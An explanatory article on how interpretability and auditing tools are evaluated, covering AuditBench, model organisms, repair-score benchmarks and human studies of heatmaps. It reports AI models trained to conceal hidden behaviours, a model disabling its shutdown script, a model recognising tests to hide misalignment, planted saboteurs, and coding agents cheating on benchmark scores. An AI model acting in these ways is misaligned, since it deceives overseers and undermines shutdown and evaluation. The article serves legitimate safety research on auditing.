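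However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The game has only one target model, and a tool that works on that model might fail on others.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit to it. The behaviours include flattering every user, giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models that were trained differently. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and half from example conversations, and some were trained more strongly than others not to confess.

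The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from 2025. It can always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has an extra tool. Once it has written 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the hidden behaviour. In each configuration, the investigator examines each target model 16 times, for a total of 896 runs.

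| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three black-box tools | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same three tools with a helper model | 51.6%, 53.2% and **58.0%** |
| Conversations that another auditing agent had already held | 30.9% |
| "Honesty" steering, a white-box tool | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes up to 100 varied test inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. The best tool raised the success rate by 22.5 percentage points when the agent had a helper, but without one, the same tools were no better than chatting.

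White-box tools did less well than black-box tools. Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any group of models, and neither did the logit lens, which shows the words a model would predict from a partly finished computation. Activation oracles were among the better white-box tools. On the easiest group of models, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best black-box tool reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the white-box tools lowered the success rate by about 3.5 percentage points. On the hardest group, no tool raised it by more than 2.1 points.

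A tool with a poor average can still help in a particular case. One model's hidden behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws. The agent succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs on this model by default, but in 8 with a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder had shown active features about AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias appeared. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools that use helpers. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose this example from 56 models, so luck may have exaggerated the improvement.

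The scoring is generous. If each successful run with the best tool contained one right guess, only about 6% of the guesses were right, and a developer would have to check many wrong leads to find one fault. Some of the other guesses may describe real oddities that the models already had. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often a tool would lead the agent to report a fault in a sound model.

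The figures have changed since the first version, in which Sheshadri and colleagues reported a default success rate of about 37%. They later found that a mistake in the training data had taught some models to write the user's next message as well as their own, so they retrained those models and repeated every experiment. Black-box tools with helpers performed best both times.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small add-on that makes a model describe its own trained behaviour. Researchers first have to train the add-on on hundreds of versions of the model with known behaviours. The paper reports a success rate of 59% with this tool, compared with 53% for the next best and 44% for the best white-box tool. These figures appear to come from the uncorrected models, so they aren't comparable with the 58.0%.

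Shenoy and colleagues also tried the add-on on a copy of the model from the original auditing game. It revealed 16 of the model's 52 trained behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them. A developer who corrected those 16 behaviours one by one would leave that objective in place. The add-on also raised false alarms, reporting deliberate underperformance in 15.8% of answers from models that didn't underperform on purpose. The rate was 33.0% for two models that did.

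### Why a useful tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without running an investigation. In one test, a language model read a fixed set of a tool's outputs and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In another, a judge that knew the behaviour decided whether each output pointed towards it. Tools that did well on these tests often did not improve the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and they found three causes.

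Agents often fail to use good tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered one of the black-box tools without a helper, the agent never used it. With a helper, the same tool reliably exposed some behaviours that the agent found in only about 15% of runs without one. The helper closes much of this gap by writing varied inputs that the agent wouldn't have written.

A tool can also distract the agent from an approach that was working. Agents that read another auditor's conversations questioned the target model only about a third as often as agents without them. With the conversations, agents found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60, so the gain and the loss almost cancelled out. Honesty steering, which alters a model's internal activity to make it more candid, did more harm. The altered models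 often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Sometimes the agent has the right evidence and draws the wrong conclusion, or none. For example, one model writes code that passes the tests for an impossible problem without solving it. A sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, a strong clue, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The judge in the second test only had to check whether a clue fit a known answer, which is much easier than thinking of the answer.

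An engineer could fail in the same ways with heatmaps of the pneumonia classifier. The heatmaps' faithfulness scores wouldn't show whether that had happened.

The size of the gap depends on the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that it may narrow as agents improve, and a stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might well have recognised the programming clue.

### How the test models affect the results

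A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known unwanted behaviour so they can test investigation methods on it. They normally check that the behaviour is there, but often don't check what else the training changed. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that these other changes can affect which tools seem useful.

Training the models from *Pando* to follow hidden decision rules had reduced their conversation scores to 85.7% of the original model's, and their score for natural-looking written reasoning to 46.7%. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with the same rules but a different training method, and most of the lost ability returned. The logit lens also improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general knowledge and conversation recovered most.

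A second set of models comes from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which trained harmless quirks into a small language model by several methods. Across 19 of these models, the logit lens's success correlated with the model's general knowledge (0.76) and conversation quality (0.61). Two of the models showed a quirk about baking cakes equally often (71%), but one chatted normally and the other kept repeating itself. The logit lens produced words related to the quirk more often for the normal model, so a developer who tested it only on the repetitive one would rate it lower.

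The way a test model is trained can also make a tool look better than it is. Training a model on one narrow subject may change its internal activity in ways that contain obvious traces of that subject, even on unrelated text. White-box tools can pick up those traces, but a fault acquired in ordinary training might leave none. This could help explain why interpretability tools mattered so much in the original auditing game, whose model learned partly from documents about its behaviour. In AuditBench, white-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents.

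Wang and colleagues then built models with three medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but honesty steering made the agent worse at finding the age bias. For the racial bias, a method related to the logit lens revealed more in models that had kept more medical knowledge (a correlation of 0.49). For the gender bias, models that were better at conversation revealed less (−0.40). Testers therefore can't adjust scores upwards on the assumption that damage to a model hides its faults.

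These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the damage itself changed the results. Still, their remedy, blending the trained model with the original, takes little work. In one example, a blend that kept 80% of the change from training showed the bias as often as the trained model did before blending. Another precaution is to test each tool on models trained in several different ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues did.

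### Behaviours that nobody planted

The same tools may work on planted behaviours and fail on natural ones. Activation oracles and two other tools didn't help in the prompt-edit test by Karvonen and colleagues, though all three had been useful in earlier auditing games. The difference can't be due to a weak agent, since the main agent was Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better with the tools. Claude Fable 5 also spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without any gain.

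Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they look out of place. If researchers train a model to keep a secret word, for example, the concept behind that word may be active just before the model answers, even though nothing in the conversation mentions it. An agent then only has to look for concepts that don't belong. A natural behaviour usually has its cause in the prompt, as when the names "max" and "min" led a model to misread a piece of code. The names belong in the code, so nothing stands out. The pneumonia classifier's fault is more like a natural behaviour, because the mark that causes it is in the X-ray.

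Supporters of these tools often say that their strength is suggesting hypotheses that an engineer can then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published examples in which a tool suggested the cause of a model's odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. Four examples can't settle whether the tools add anything, but they show that a fair test needs a comparison agent that has only the description.

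*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, also concludes that current tools of this kind don't yet give auditing agents clear gains. Karvonen and colleagues' experiment covers only behaviours whose causes someone can check by editing the prompt. White-box tools may be most valuable for behaviours that can't be checked this way, but it is also hardest to test whether the tools work on those behaviours.

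### Scoring an explanation by the repair

After an audit describes a fault, an engineer still has to fix it. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes EvalXRL, a benchmark that scores explanation methods by how much they help with this repair. It covers reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. The paper presents a design and hypotheses, and leaves the first trial to a follow-up paper.

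In each test, an AI coding agent receives a broken reinforcement-learning agent, its source code and one explanation method. It can run experiments, use the method as often as its budget allows, change the code and retrain the agent. It doesn't have to say what was wrong. If P is the agent's performance on its task, the score is:

- repair score = (P after repair − P when broken) / (P of a sound agent − P when broken)

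Suppose an agent that controls the cooling of a data centre scores 100 when it works properly and 40 when broken. If the coding agent brings it back to 85, it has recovered 45 of the 60 lost points, so the repair score is 0.75. The main score is limited to the range from 0 to 1, which would hide a repair that made the agent worse, so Rachum and colleagues plan to report the score without those limits as well.

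A good coding agent could fix many faults without an explanation, so the design has two controls. In one, the agent gets no explanation method. In the other, which Rachum and colleagues call the "cheat oracle", it gets a plain description of the fault. If the repair scores were 0.5 without a method and 0.9 with the description, a method that led to a score of 0.75 would have added 0.25 out of a possible 0.4 or so. The 0.1 between 0.9 and a perfect score of 1 would come from the difficulty of making the repair even with a perfect diagnosis. The score with the description isn't a strict upper limit, since an explanation might contain details that are more useful for the repair.

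One proposed fault makes an agent short-sighted. The agent moves around a grid collecting large treasures worth 10 and small ones worth 1. Each step needed to reach a treasure multiplies its value by a setting called the discount factor. At the normal setting of 0.99, a large treasure four steps away is worth 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6, and a small one a single step away is worth 0.99. At the faulty setting of 0.3, the large treasure is worth about 0.08 and the small one 0.3, so the agent prefers nearby small treasures to distant large ones.

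This fault may be too easy, because a coding agent can notice the number 0.3 in the code without using an explanation. Other proposed faults are harder. In one, the cooling agent was trained in summer and now has to work in winter, so the code contains no bug.

Rachum and colleagues predict that, for at least one fault, using at least one method will give worse results than using none, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. AuditBench makes this prediction plausible. They also warn that each score will partly reflect the documentation and examples that come with a method, so a better manual could raise the score of an unchanged method.

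A repair score is only as reliable as the performance measure it is based on. The pneumonia classifier's performance would have to be measured on data from Indiana or another hospital outside the training set, because a good repair can lower the score at the training hospitals. Coding agents may also exploit the measure. When Anthropic (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in other models, 2.4% of the 1,601 runs involved cheating. Some agents submitted the same method repeatedly in the hope of a lucky score, and others built training data that imitated the benchmark. EvalXRL prevents tampering by keeping the scoring software where the coding agent can't alter it, but this wouldn't prevent repeated submissions.

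### Whether the results apply to human engineers

Rachum and colleagues argue that an explanation that doesn't help a language model is unlikely to help a person, although one that helps a model may not help a person either. The first claim is doubtful for heatmaps. A person can see at a glance that a bright patch lies over a metal token, but an agent that receives the same map as a table of numbers might miss it. The agent probably does better than a person with long lists of features. Rachum and colleagues suggest checking how closely the coding agent's verdicts agree with those of about 12 people with software experience, and they would use the benchmark only as a filter until someone has done this.

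Anthropic found that its auditing agent sometimes lost track of long investigations in a way that a person wouldn't, and warns against firm conclusions about which tools would help human auditors. Agents that ignored a tool in two-thirds of runs may also be poor substitutes for an engineer who has chosen to install it.

AI agents now do much of the debugging, so it is useful to know what helps them even if people need something different. People and agents can also work together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that would sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Few tests include harmless models, but five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate reliably, and the three saboteurs had not been trained in concealment.

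### Google DeepMind's turn to practical tasks

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had come to favour this kind of evaluation by the end of 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team has given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and now measures progress by practical tasks. The team considers a task good if success at it would convince researchers that they were closer to the final goal.

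Its main example of what went wrong is the team's own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team tried to make them reproduce a model's activity more accurately with the same number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much accuracy was enough, or what an autoencoder with a better score would be good for. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but mostly they didn't. The autoencoders were still good at finding things nobody was looking for, but the team decided that this didn't justify so much of the field's effort.

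The team also recommends trying simple methods first. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and found that two conflicting instructions were causing the behavior. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its internals.

Behavioural tests aren't always enough. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers weakened that recognition inside the model using steering, a simple white-box method, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than steering.

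Practical tasks can mislead too. The team's example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that lies without writing them. The team is also wary of model organisms, which it considers artificial enough that researchers may be studying quirks that no other models have.

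Some researchers object to the whole approach. One reply to the team's post argues that nobody can plan the most important discoveries around a practical goal, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be used. The team accepts that this might be true and wants part of the field to continue basic research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, makes a narrower complaint that if white-box tools always have to beat black-box ones, the only research to continue will be the research that passes this test, which may not be the research that leads to understanding.

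The second objection is weaker when the task itself requires understanding, as the original auditing game did. It is also about which research to pursue, whereas an engineer with a faulty model has to choose which tool to use now. If a sparse autoencoder finds fewer faults this year than a helper model with 100 test questions, the engineer should start with the questions, even if studying autoencoders turns out to be better for science.

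## Does a high score show that an explanation helps an engineer?

Suppose an engineer reads that a heatmap method has the best deletion score on ImageNet, and installs it to look for faults in the pneumonia classifier. The score is a good reason to choose that method only if five things are true:

1. **The metric captures its property.** A good deletion score has to mean that the heatmaps are faithful.
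2. **The result holds for this model.** The method has to be as faithful on chest X-rays as it was on ImageNet.
3. **The task needs that property.** More faithful heatmaps have to make the fault easier to find.
4. **The user can extract the information.** The engineer has to notice the corner and understand what it means.
5. **The explanation beats cheaper means.** The engineer couldn't have found the fault as easily without it.

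Researchers have found evidence against all five premises, but there is something to say in defence of each.

### Whether the metric captures its property

Metrics for the same property often disagree, so they can't all be measuring it well. In tests on models that read documents, *DocXEval* (2026) found that five faithfulness metrics agreed strongly with each other, while two others did not correlate with the rest. The agreement among the five is only weak evidence that they are accurate, because they all work by altering the input and could share the same errors.

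Some metrics fail more badly than that. *SAEBench* (2025), the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, includes a spurious correlation removal metric, which appears to test what an engineer needs. The tester trains a simple classifier on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. The tester then switches off the autoencoder features most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

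*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) applied this metric to four autoencoders at many points during training. With 500 features switched off, the scores fell as training went on, which would mean that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With only ten switched off, the scores still fell for two of the four. On artificial data with known features, the metric could give better scores to autoencoders that recovered those features less well.

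The same audit is also the best defence of automated metrics, because it shows that testers can find the bad ones. Chanin checked whether a metric's scores rise during training, stay the same when the test is repeated, and match the truth where it is known. The most reliable metric tests whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, using 113 datasets instead of the five in an older version. Its scores varied by about 0.2% between repeated runs, compared with 6% for spurious correlation removal with 500 features.

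Even the good metrics ranked autoencoders better when the differences between them were large. The metrics' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 when the autoencoders had very different designs, but 0.08 when they differed in only one setting, as they usually do when developers choose between them.

### Whether the result holds for another model

Even a valid metric gives a result only for the models and data tested. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared ten explanation methods on images, film reviews, source code and malware. Integrated gradients was among the best on most of the data but did poorly on a detector of malicious PDF files. LIME and a version of SHAP became less faithful as the images became more complex.

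Even when explanation methods are tested on the model that the engineer wants to debug, ordinary removal tests can give absurd results. He and colleagues deleted a fifth of the words in a piece of code and recorded how far a vulnerability detector's score fell. It fell by 72% when they deleted the words that integrated gradients ranked highest, but by 88% when they deleted words at random.

They therefore designed three "trend tests", which check whether an explanation changes in step with the model or the input:

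- In the first test, the tester gradually trains a trojan into the model, such as a rule that responds to a white square in the corner, and saves copies along the way. As the model responds more strongly to the square, more of the explanation should fall on it.
- In the second, the tester shows the finished trojan model a growing part of the square. The explanation should cover more of the square as the model's response increases.
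- The third needs no trojan. The tester saves copies of a model during ordinary training and checks whether the most important features change most when the model's error is changing most.

The score is the correlation between the two trends. A method can score well on one test and badly on another. In He and colleagues' examples, plain gradient maps scored 0.98 on the growing trojan but −0.88 on the growing square. He and colleagues average the three scores and look for methods that do well on all of them.

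They then checked whether the scores could help someone choose a method for debugging. They trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. It was 90% accurate on the backgrounds alone and 58% accurate on the objects alone, so it relied mostly on the backgrounds. A combination of SmoothGrad-Squared and integrated gradients ranked higher on the trend tests than integrated gradients alone. The combination's heatmaps had a visual similarity of 0.81 to an ideal map of the background, compared with 0.25 for integrated gradients alone. An engineer who followed the trend tests would therefore have chosen the method that showed the classifier's reliance on backgrounds.

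This is a success for an automated score, but a small one, because it covers one model and two methods, and nobody used the heatmaps to find or repair anything. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, plain SmoothGrad-Squared scored below 0.08 on a very similar fault by the same similarity measure. The difference may come from the added integrated gradients or from the models, and an engineer couldn't tell which without running the test again. Two of the trend tests require a trojan, and the third requires copies of the model saved during training, which an outside tester probably won't have.

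### Whether the task needs the property

The best-known evidence against faithfulness scores comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and measured how much heatmaps helped them predict a classifier's outputs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests.

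Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. The first told huskies from wolves using the background. The second separated two families of leaves that untrained people can't tell apart by shape. The third often confused two species of fox. The table shows people's accuracy with each kind of heatmap divided by their accuracy without heatmaps, so a score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. Bold marks the statistically significant improvements.

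| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control that ignores the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (covering one patch at a time) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |

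Colin and colleagues found a weak and possibly negative relationship between these results and the methods' deletion scores. Some of the methods that helped least on the first two tasks had some of the best deletion scores.

They suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because a heatmap shows which part of an image influences the model's output but not which feature of that part matters. Someone who learns that the ears matter still doesn't know whether the model responds to large ears or pointed ones. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions they highlighted looked alike in the two categories.

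These results don't show that engineers can do without faithful explanations. The correlation is based on six methods, three tasks and one metric, deletion, which has known problems. The control heatmaps, which had nothing to do with the model, never helped significantly. The results fit a simpler reading, in which an explanation has to reflect the model to be useful, but differences in deletion score between established methods are a poor guide to which will help most. Heatmaps also helped on the husky task, which is the closest to the pneumonia case. In that case, knowing where to look may be enough, because a metal token looks nothing like a lung.

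Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about using sparse autoencoders to change a model's behaviour. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, they trained 90 autoencoders on three language models. They scored each one on how well a language model could describe its features, and on how well amplifying those features steered the writing of the model it was trained on towards a chosen concept. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, which means that in a random pair of these autoencoders, the one with the better descriptions would also be better at steering about 65% of the time.

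The link between description scores and steering disappeared when Wang and colleagues kept only the features that most changed the model's predictions of the next word. A developer who wants to understand what a feature responds to has good reason to look at description scores, but one who wants to repair the model's output should measure steering directly. Another language model judged the steering in this study, so the steering score is also a proxy.

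### Whether the user can extract the information

Even an explanation with the right information may not help its reader. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 200 people tried to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. One stretch of each curve had a peak for one category or a valley for the other, hidden among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap showed people where to look. For some people it covered exactly that stretch, while for others Baer and colleagues moved it sideways so that it covered only part of the stretch.

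After 20 practice curves with the right answers, people predicted the AI's output on 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap between heatmap and the right stretch | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

An improvement from 55% to 70% made no meaningful difference to users, though it would look impressive in a paper about a new explanation method. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 answers right, but many others did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. When asked what the AI was looking for, six people in that group described only the highlighting, so they may never have looked at the curve underneath.

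The experiment had no group without heatmaps, and engineers with more time and training might do better. But the experiment is the cleanest test so far of whether higher correctness helps people, because only the correctness of the heatmaps changed.

Users also behave differently when the explanation isn't the main thing they have to think about. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether the fat content was above a certain level. The AI was right 75% of the time. The explanation was either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised.

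In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, a different group got the AI's advice and made their own decision about each meal, and 65 of them saw explanations.

| Result | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: share who preferred this kind | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: share who preferred this kind | 37% | 63% |
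| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct decisions when the AI was wrong | **63%** | 48% |

Nothing in the proxy task's results suggested that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes, which is the part of this experiment closest to a tester's job. In the real task, people preferred the kind of explanation that was less helpful for catching mistakes. They preferred the more helpful kind in the proxy task, but Buçinca and colleagues think that was because it took less effort to understand.

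They think this is because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone with a decision to make can skip it and accept the AI's advice. An interview study partly supports this. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention.

AI agents also have trouble extracting information, as the tool-to-agent gap in AuditBench shows. When a user fails, the information may have been missing, or the user may have failed to extract it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) separates these possibilities by comparing the user with an ideal reasoner who makes the best use of the same information. In the paper's example, the user sees a model's most important sparse autoencoder features and has to work out whether its training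 data included toxic comments.

Three features gave the ideal reasoner nearly everything it needed. The actual user, a language model, was only two percentage points more accurate with three features than with none, and four points more accurate with five. The three features contained most of the useful information, but the user wasn't using it. In a case like this, a developer should improve the display or train the users before replacing the explanation method.

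### Whether something cheaper would do as well

Simpler tools sometimes do better than an explanation method, even on tests that researchers designed for that method. *SAEBench* reports that baseline methods outperformed sparse autoencoders on several of its tasks. A behavioural test is also usually a quicker way to check a suspected fault than an explanation method.

Another objection comes from a mathematical proof by Guo and colleagues that many explanations are useless to an ideal reasoner who knows how inputs, outputs and correct answers are related. A heatmap is calculated from an X-ray and the model's output, so a reasoner who already has both learns nothing new from it about whether the patient is sick. But people aren't ideal reasoners, and a heatmap can draw a doctor's attention to a visible shadow they had missed.

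The proof also doesn't apply to an engineer who is trying to find out whether the model is faulty. Two classifiers can give the same X-ray the same score, one because of the lungs and the other because of the mark. The engineer could tell them apart with a faithful heatmap, but not from the X-ray and the score alone. Testing both models on altered images would also reveal the difference, but only if the engineer thought of the right alteration.

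### What an explanation is worth to a decision

Guo and colleagues propose measuring an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The tester has to specify the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine which action is best, how likely those facts are, and the cost or benefit of each result. Then:

- value of an explanation = expected result of the best decision with it − expected result of the best decision without it

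Suppose 20% of a company's models are faulty. Shipping a faulty model costs 100, and retraining a model costs 10 and always removes the fault. With no other information, shipping a model has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the company should retrain every model at a cost of 10 each.

Now suppose one explanation method leads engineers to flag 90% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. Another leads them to flag 60% of the faulty models and 50% of the sound ones. For every 100 models:

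| | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged models | 26, of which 18 are faulty | 52, of which 12 are faulty |
| Other models | 74, of which 2 are faulty | 48, of which 8 are faulty |
| Chance that an unflagged model is faulty | 2.7% | 16.7% |
| Best decision | Retrain flagged models and ship the rest | Retrain every model |
| Average cost per model | 4.6 | 10 |

Shipping is cheaper than retraining only when the chance of a fault is below 10%. With the first method, the company can ship the unflagged models, at an average cost of (26 × 10 + 2 × 100) / 100 = 4.6. The explanation is worth 5.4 per model. A perfect explanation would reduce the cost to 2 and be worth 8.

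The second method is worth nothing here because the company should retrain every model whether or not an engineer flags it, even though a large enough study would find that the method beats guessing. If retraining cost 20 instead of 10, the method would be worth 1.6, because the company could save money by shipping the unflagged models. Its detection and false-alarm rates would be the same in both cases, so the company can't work out how much the explanation is worth from those rates alone.

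The calculation also accounts for tools the company already uses. If the company already runs a behavioural test that flags the same models as the first method, the explanation adds nothing. Guo and colleagues define the "human-complementary" value as the part of the possible improvement that people's own decisions don't already capture. They also measure the behavioural value, the improvement when real users receive the explanation.

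They applied these ideas to two earlier experiments. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, which they were bad at without help. LIME heatmaps raised their accuracy by ten percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by seven, and the margins of error overlapped. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. In the analysis, most of these explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own judgments lacked, which may explain why they had so little effect.

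Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, recommends such checks before a user study. Researchers should first calculate whether better information about each case could improve the decision much. They should then ask people to decide without explanations and see how much room for improvement remains. Testing the explanation on people is worthwhile only if both checks show that decisions could improve enough. Researchers can then compare the improvement they observe with the largest one possible.

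In debugging, an engineer decides which repaired model to use, and the result is that model's accuracy on new data. But engineers rarely know what share of their models are faulty or how much harm a fault will do. Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the explanation's value over a range of possible harms and reporting the worst case. This helps when the harm is uncertain, but the calculation also requires a list of the possible facts, which nobody can write in advance for a fault that nobody has thought of. The approach therefore suits a decision about releasing a model better than an open-ended search for faults.

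### What automated scores are good for

Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, defend automated metrics for a narrower use. An explanation system has a part that calculates the explanation and a part that presents it to users. They argue that researchers should mostly check the calculation with algorithms and the presentation with user studies. If engineers misread a SHAP chart, for example, that is a reason to change the chart, but it is little evidence that SHAP calculated the wrong numbers.

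They also point out serious problems with user studies, whose results are often inconsistent and may apply only to the setting in which researchers collected them. Changing a study usually means recruiting people again, whereas calculating another automated metric on the same explanations takes little extra work. User studies aren't always expensive, though. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one more heatmap method on one task costs about $50. Engineers' time costs far more, so the case for automated metrics is strongest where the users are experts.

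Sokol and Vogt hope that researchers can build a library of tested components, so that some new systems won't need a full evaluation. They suggest that new algorithms for counterfactual explanations would need only automated checks, because researchers have already tested that kind of explanation thoroughly on people. That seems too optimistic, because counterfactual examples helped people find the flaw in a *Space Invaders* agent but did not help non-experts diagnose a driving agent's crashes.

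Automated metrics can also rule out bad methods, such as one that produces the same heatmap for every model, before anyone spends time on a user study. A failed test still needs interpretation, because Guided Backpropagation fails the random-model test but highlighted a planted background fairly well. A developer with 20 candidate methods could reasonably use automated metrics to discard the worst, then test the rest on the real task. The table lists suggested measures for each engineering and testing task.

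| Task | Most direct measure | Scores that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Notice an unsuspected fault | Faults confirmed in a fixed time, with and without the explanation | Average deletion score, which hardly changes if the method misses a rare fault |
| Find the cause of a known fault | Share of users who correctly name a planted cause | Agreement with human outlines, which favours maps that hide the fault |
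| Clear a sound model | False-alarm rate on sound models, alongside the detection rate | Detection rate alone, which rewards rejecting everything |
| Predict outputs on untested inputs | Gain in correct predictions over a baseline, with the model's mistakes counted separately | Users' ratings of their own understanding |
| Choose and check a repair | Performance of the repaired model on outside data, compared with a repair made without the explanation | Description scores for autoencoder features, which say little about steering |
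| Give evidence to a reviewer | Difference in approval between sound and faulty models | Trust and satisfaction ratings for a single model |

The measures in the middle column take more work, and most require a planted fault or a model whose behaviour the testers already know. They can still mislead if the planted fault is unlike a real one. But they depend on fewer of the five premises, because they measure how well users do the task and, with a good baseline, how much better they do with the explanation than without it.

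### Explanations that make predictions

An engineer can also test a particular explanation without giving it a score. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should hold explanations of a model's internal workings to the standards of a scientific theory. In their view, repairing a known fault requires a falsifiable explanation, one that a test could prove wrong. Detecting a bad reason behind a correct output requires an explanation that is reproducible on other data, and anticipating new failures requires one that makes correct predictions about them.

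One of their examples is a translation model that has to choose a gender for "doctor" in Spanish. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form, and every doctor in the training data is a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would suggest a bias, or to men, which would not. Testing it on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with a different job could show which, because the neuron would be active under only one of the two explanations. More examples of male doctors can't, because it would be active under both.

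Lee and colleagues think current methods often fall short. Changing one sparse autoencoder feature can affect several behaviours, and may work on one input but not on a similar one. They describe a feature linked to refusing requests that appeared when researchers used chat data but did not carry over to ordinary web text. An engineer's repair based on that feature might work only in some conversations.

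By these standards, "the mark raises the score" is a better explanation of the pneumonia classifier than "the corner is important", because a test could more easily prove it wrong. An engineer who starts from a heatmap usually has only the vaguer claim and has to work out the specific one before testing it.

Lee and colleagues offer an argument and examples from earlier research, but they haven't tested whether engineers who follow these standards repair more faults. Checking predictions doesn't replace metrics when a developer has to choose among many explanation methods, because someone has to turn each method's output into a claim and design a test for it. For a single suspected fault, however, the test uses the right model and task, and the engineer can run it regardless of the explanation method's ImageNet score.
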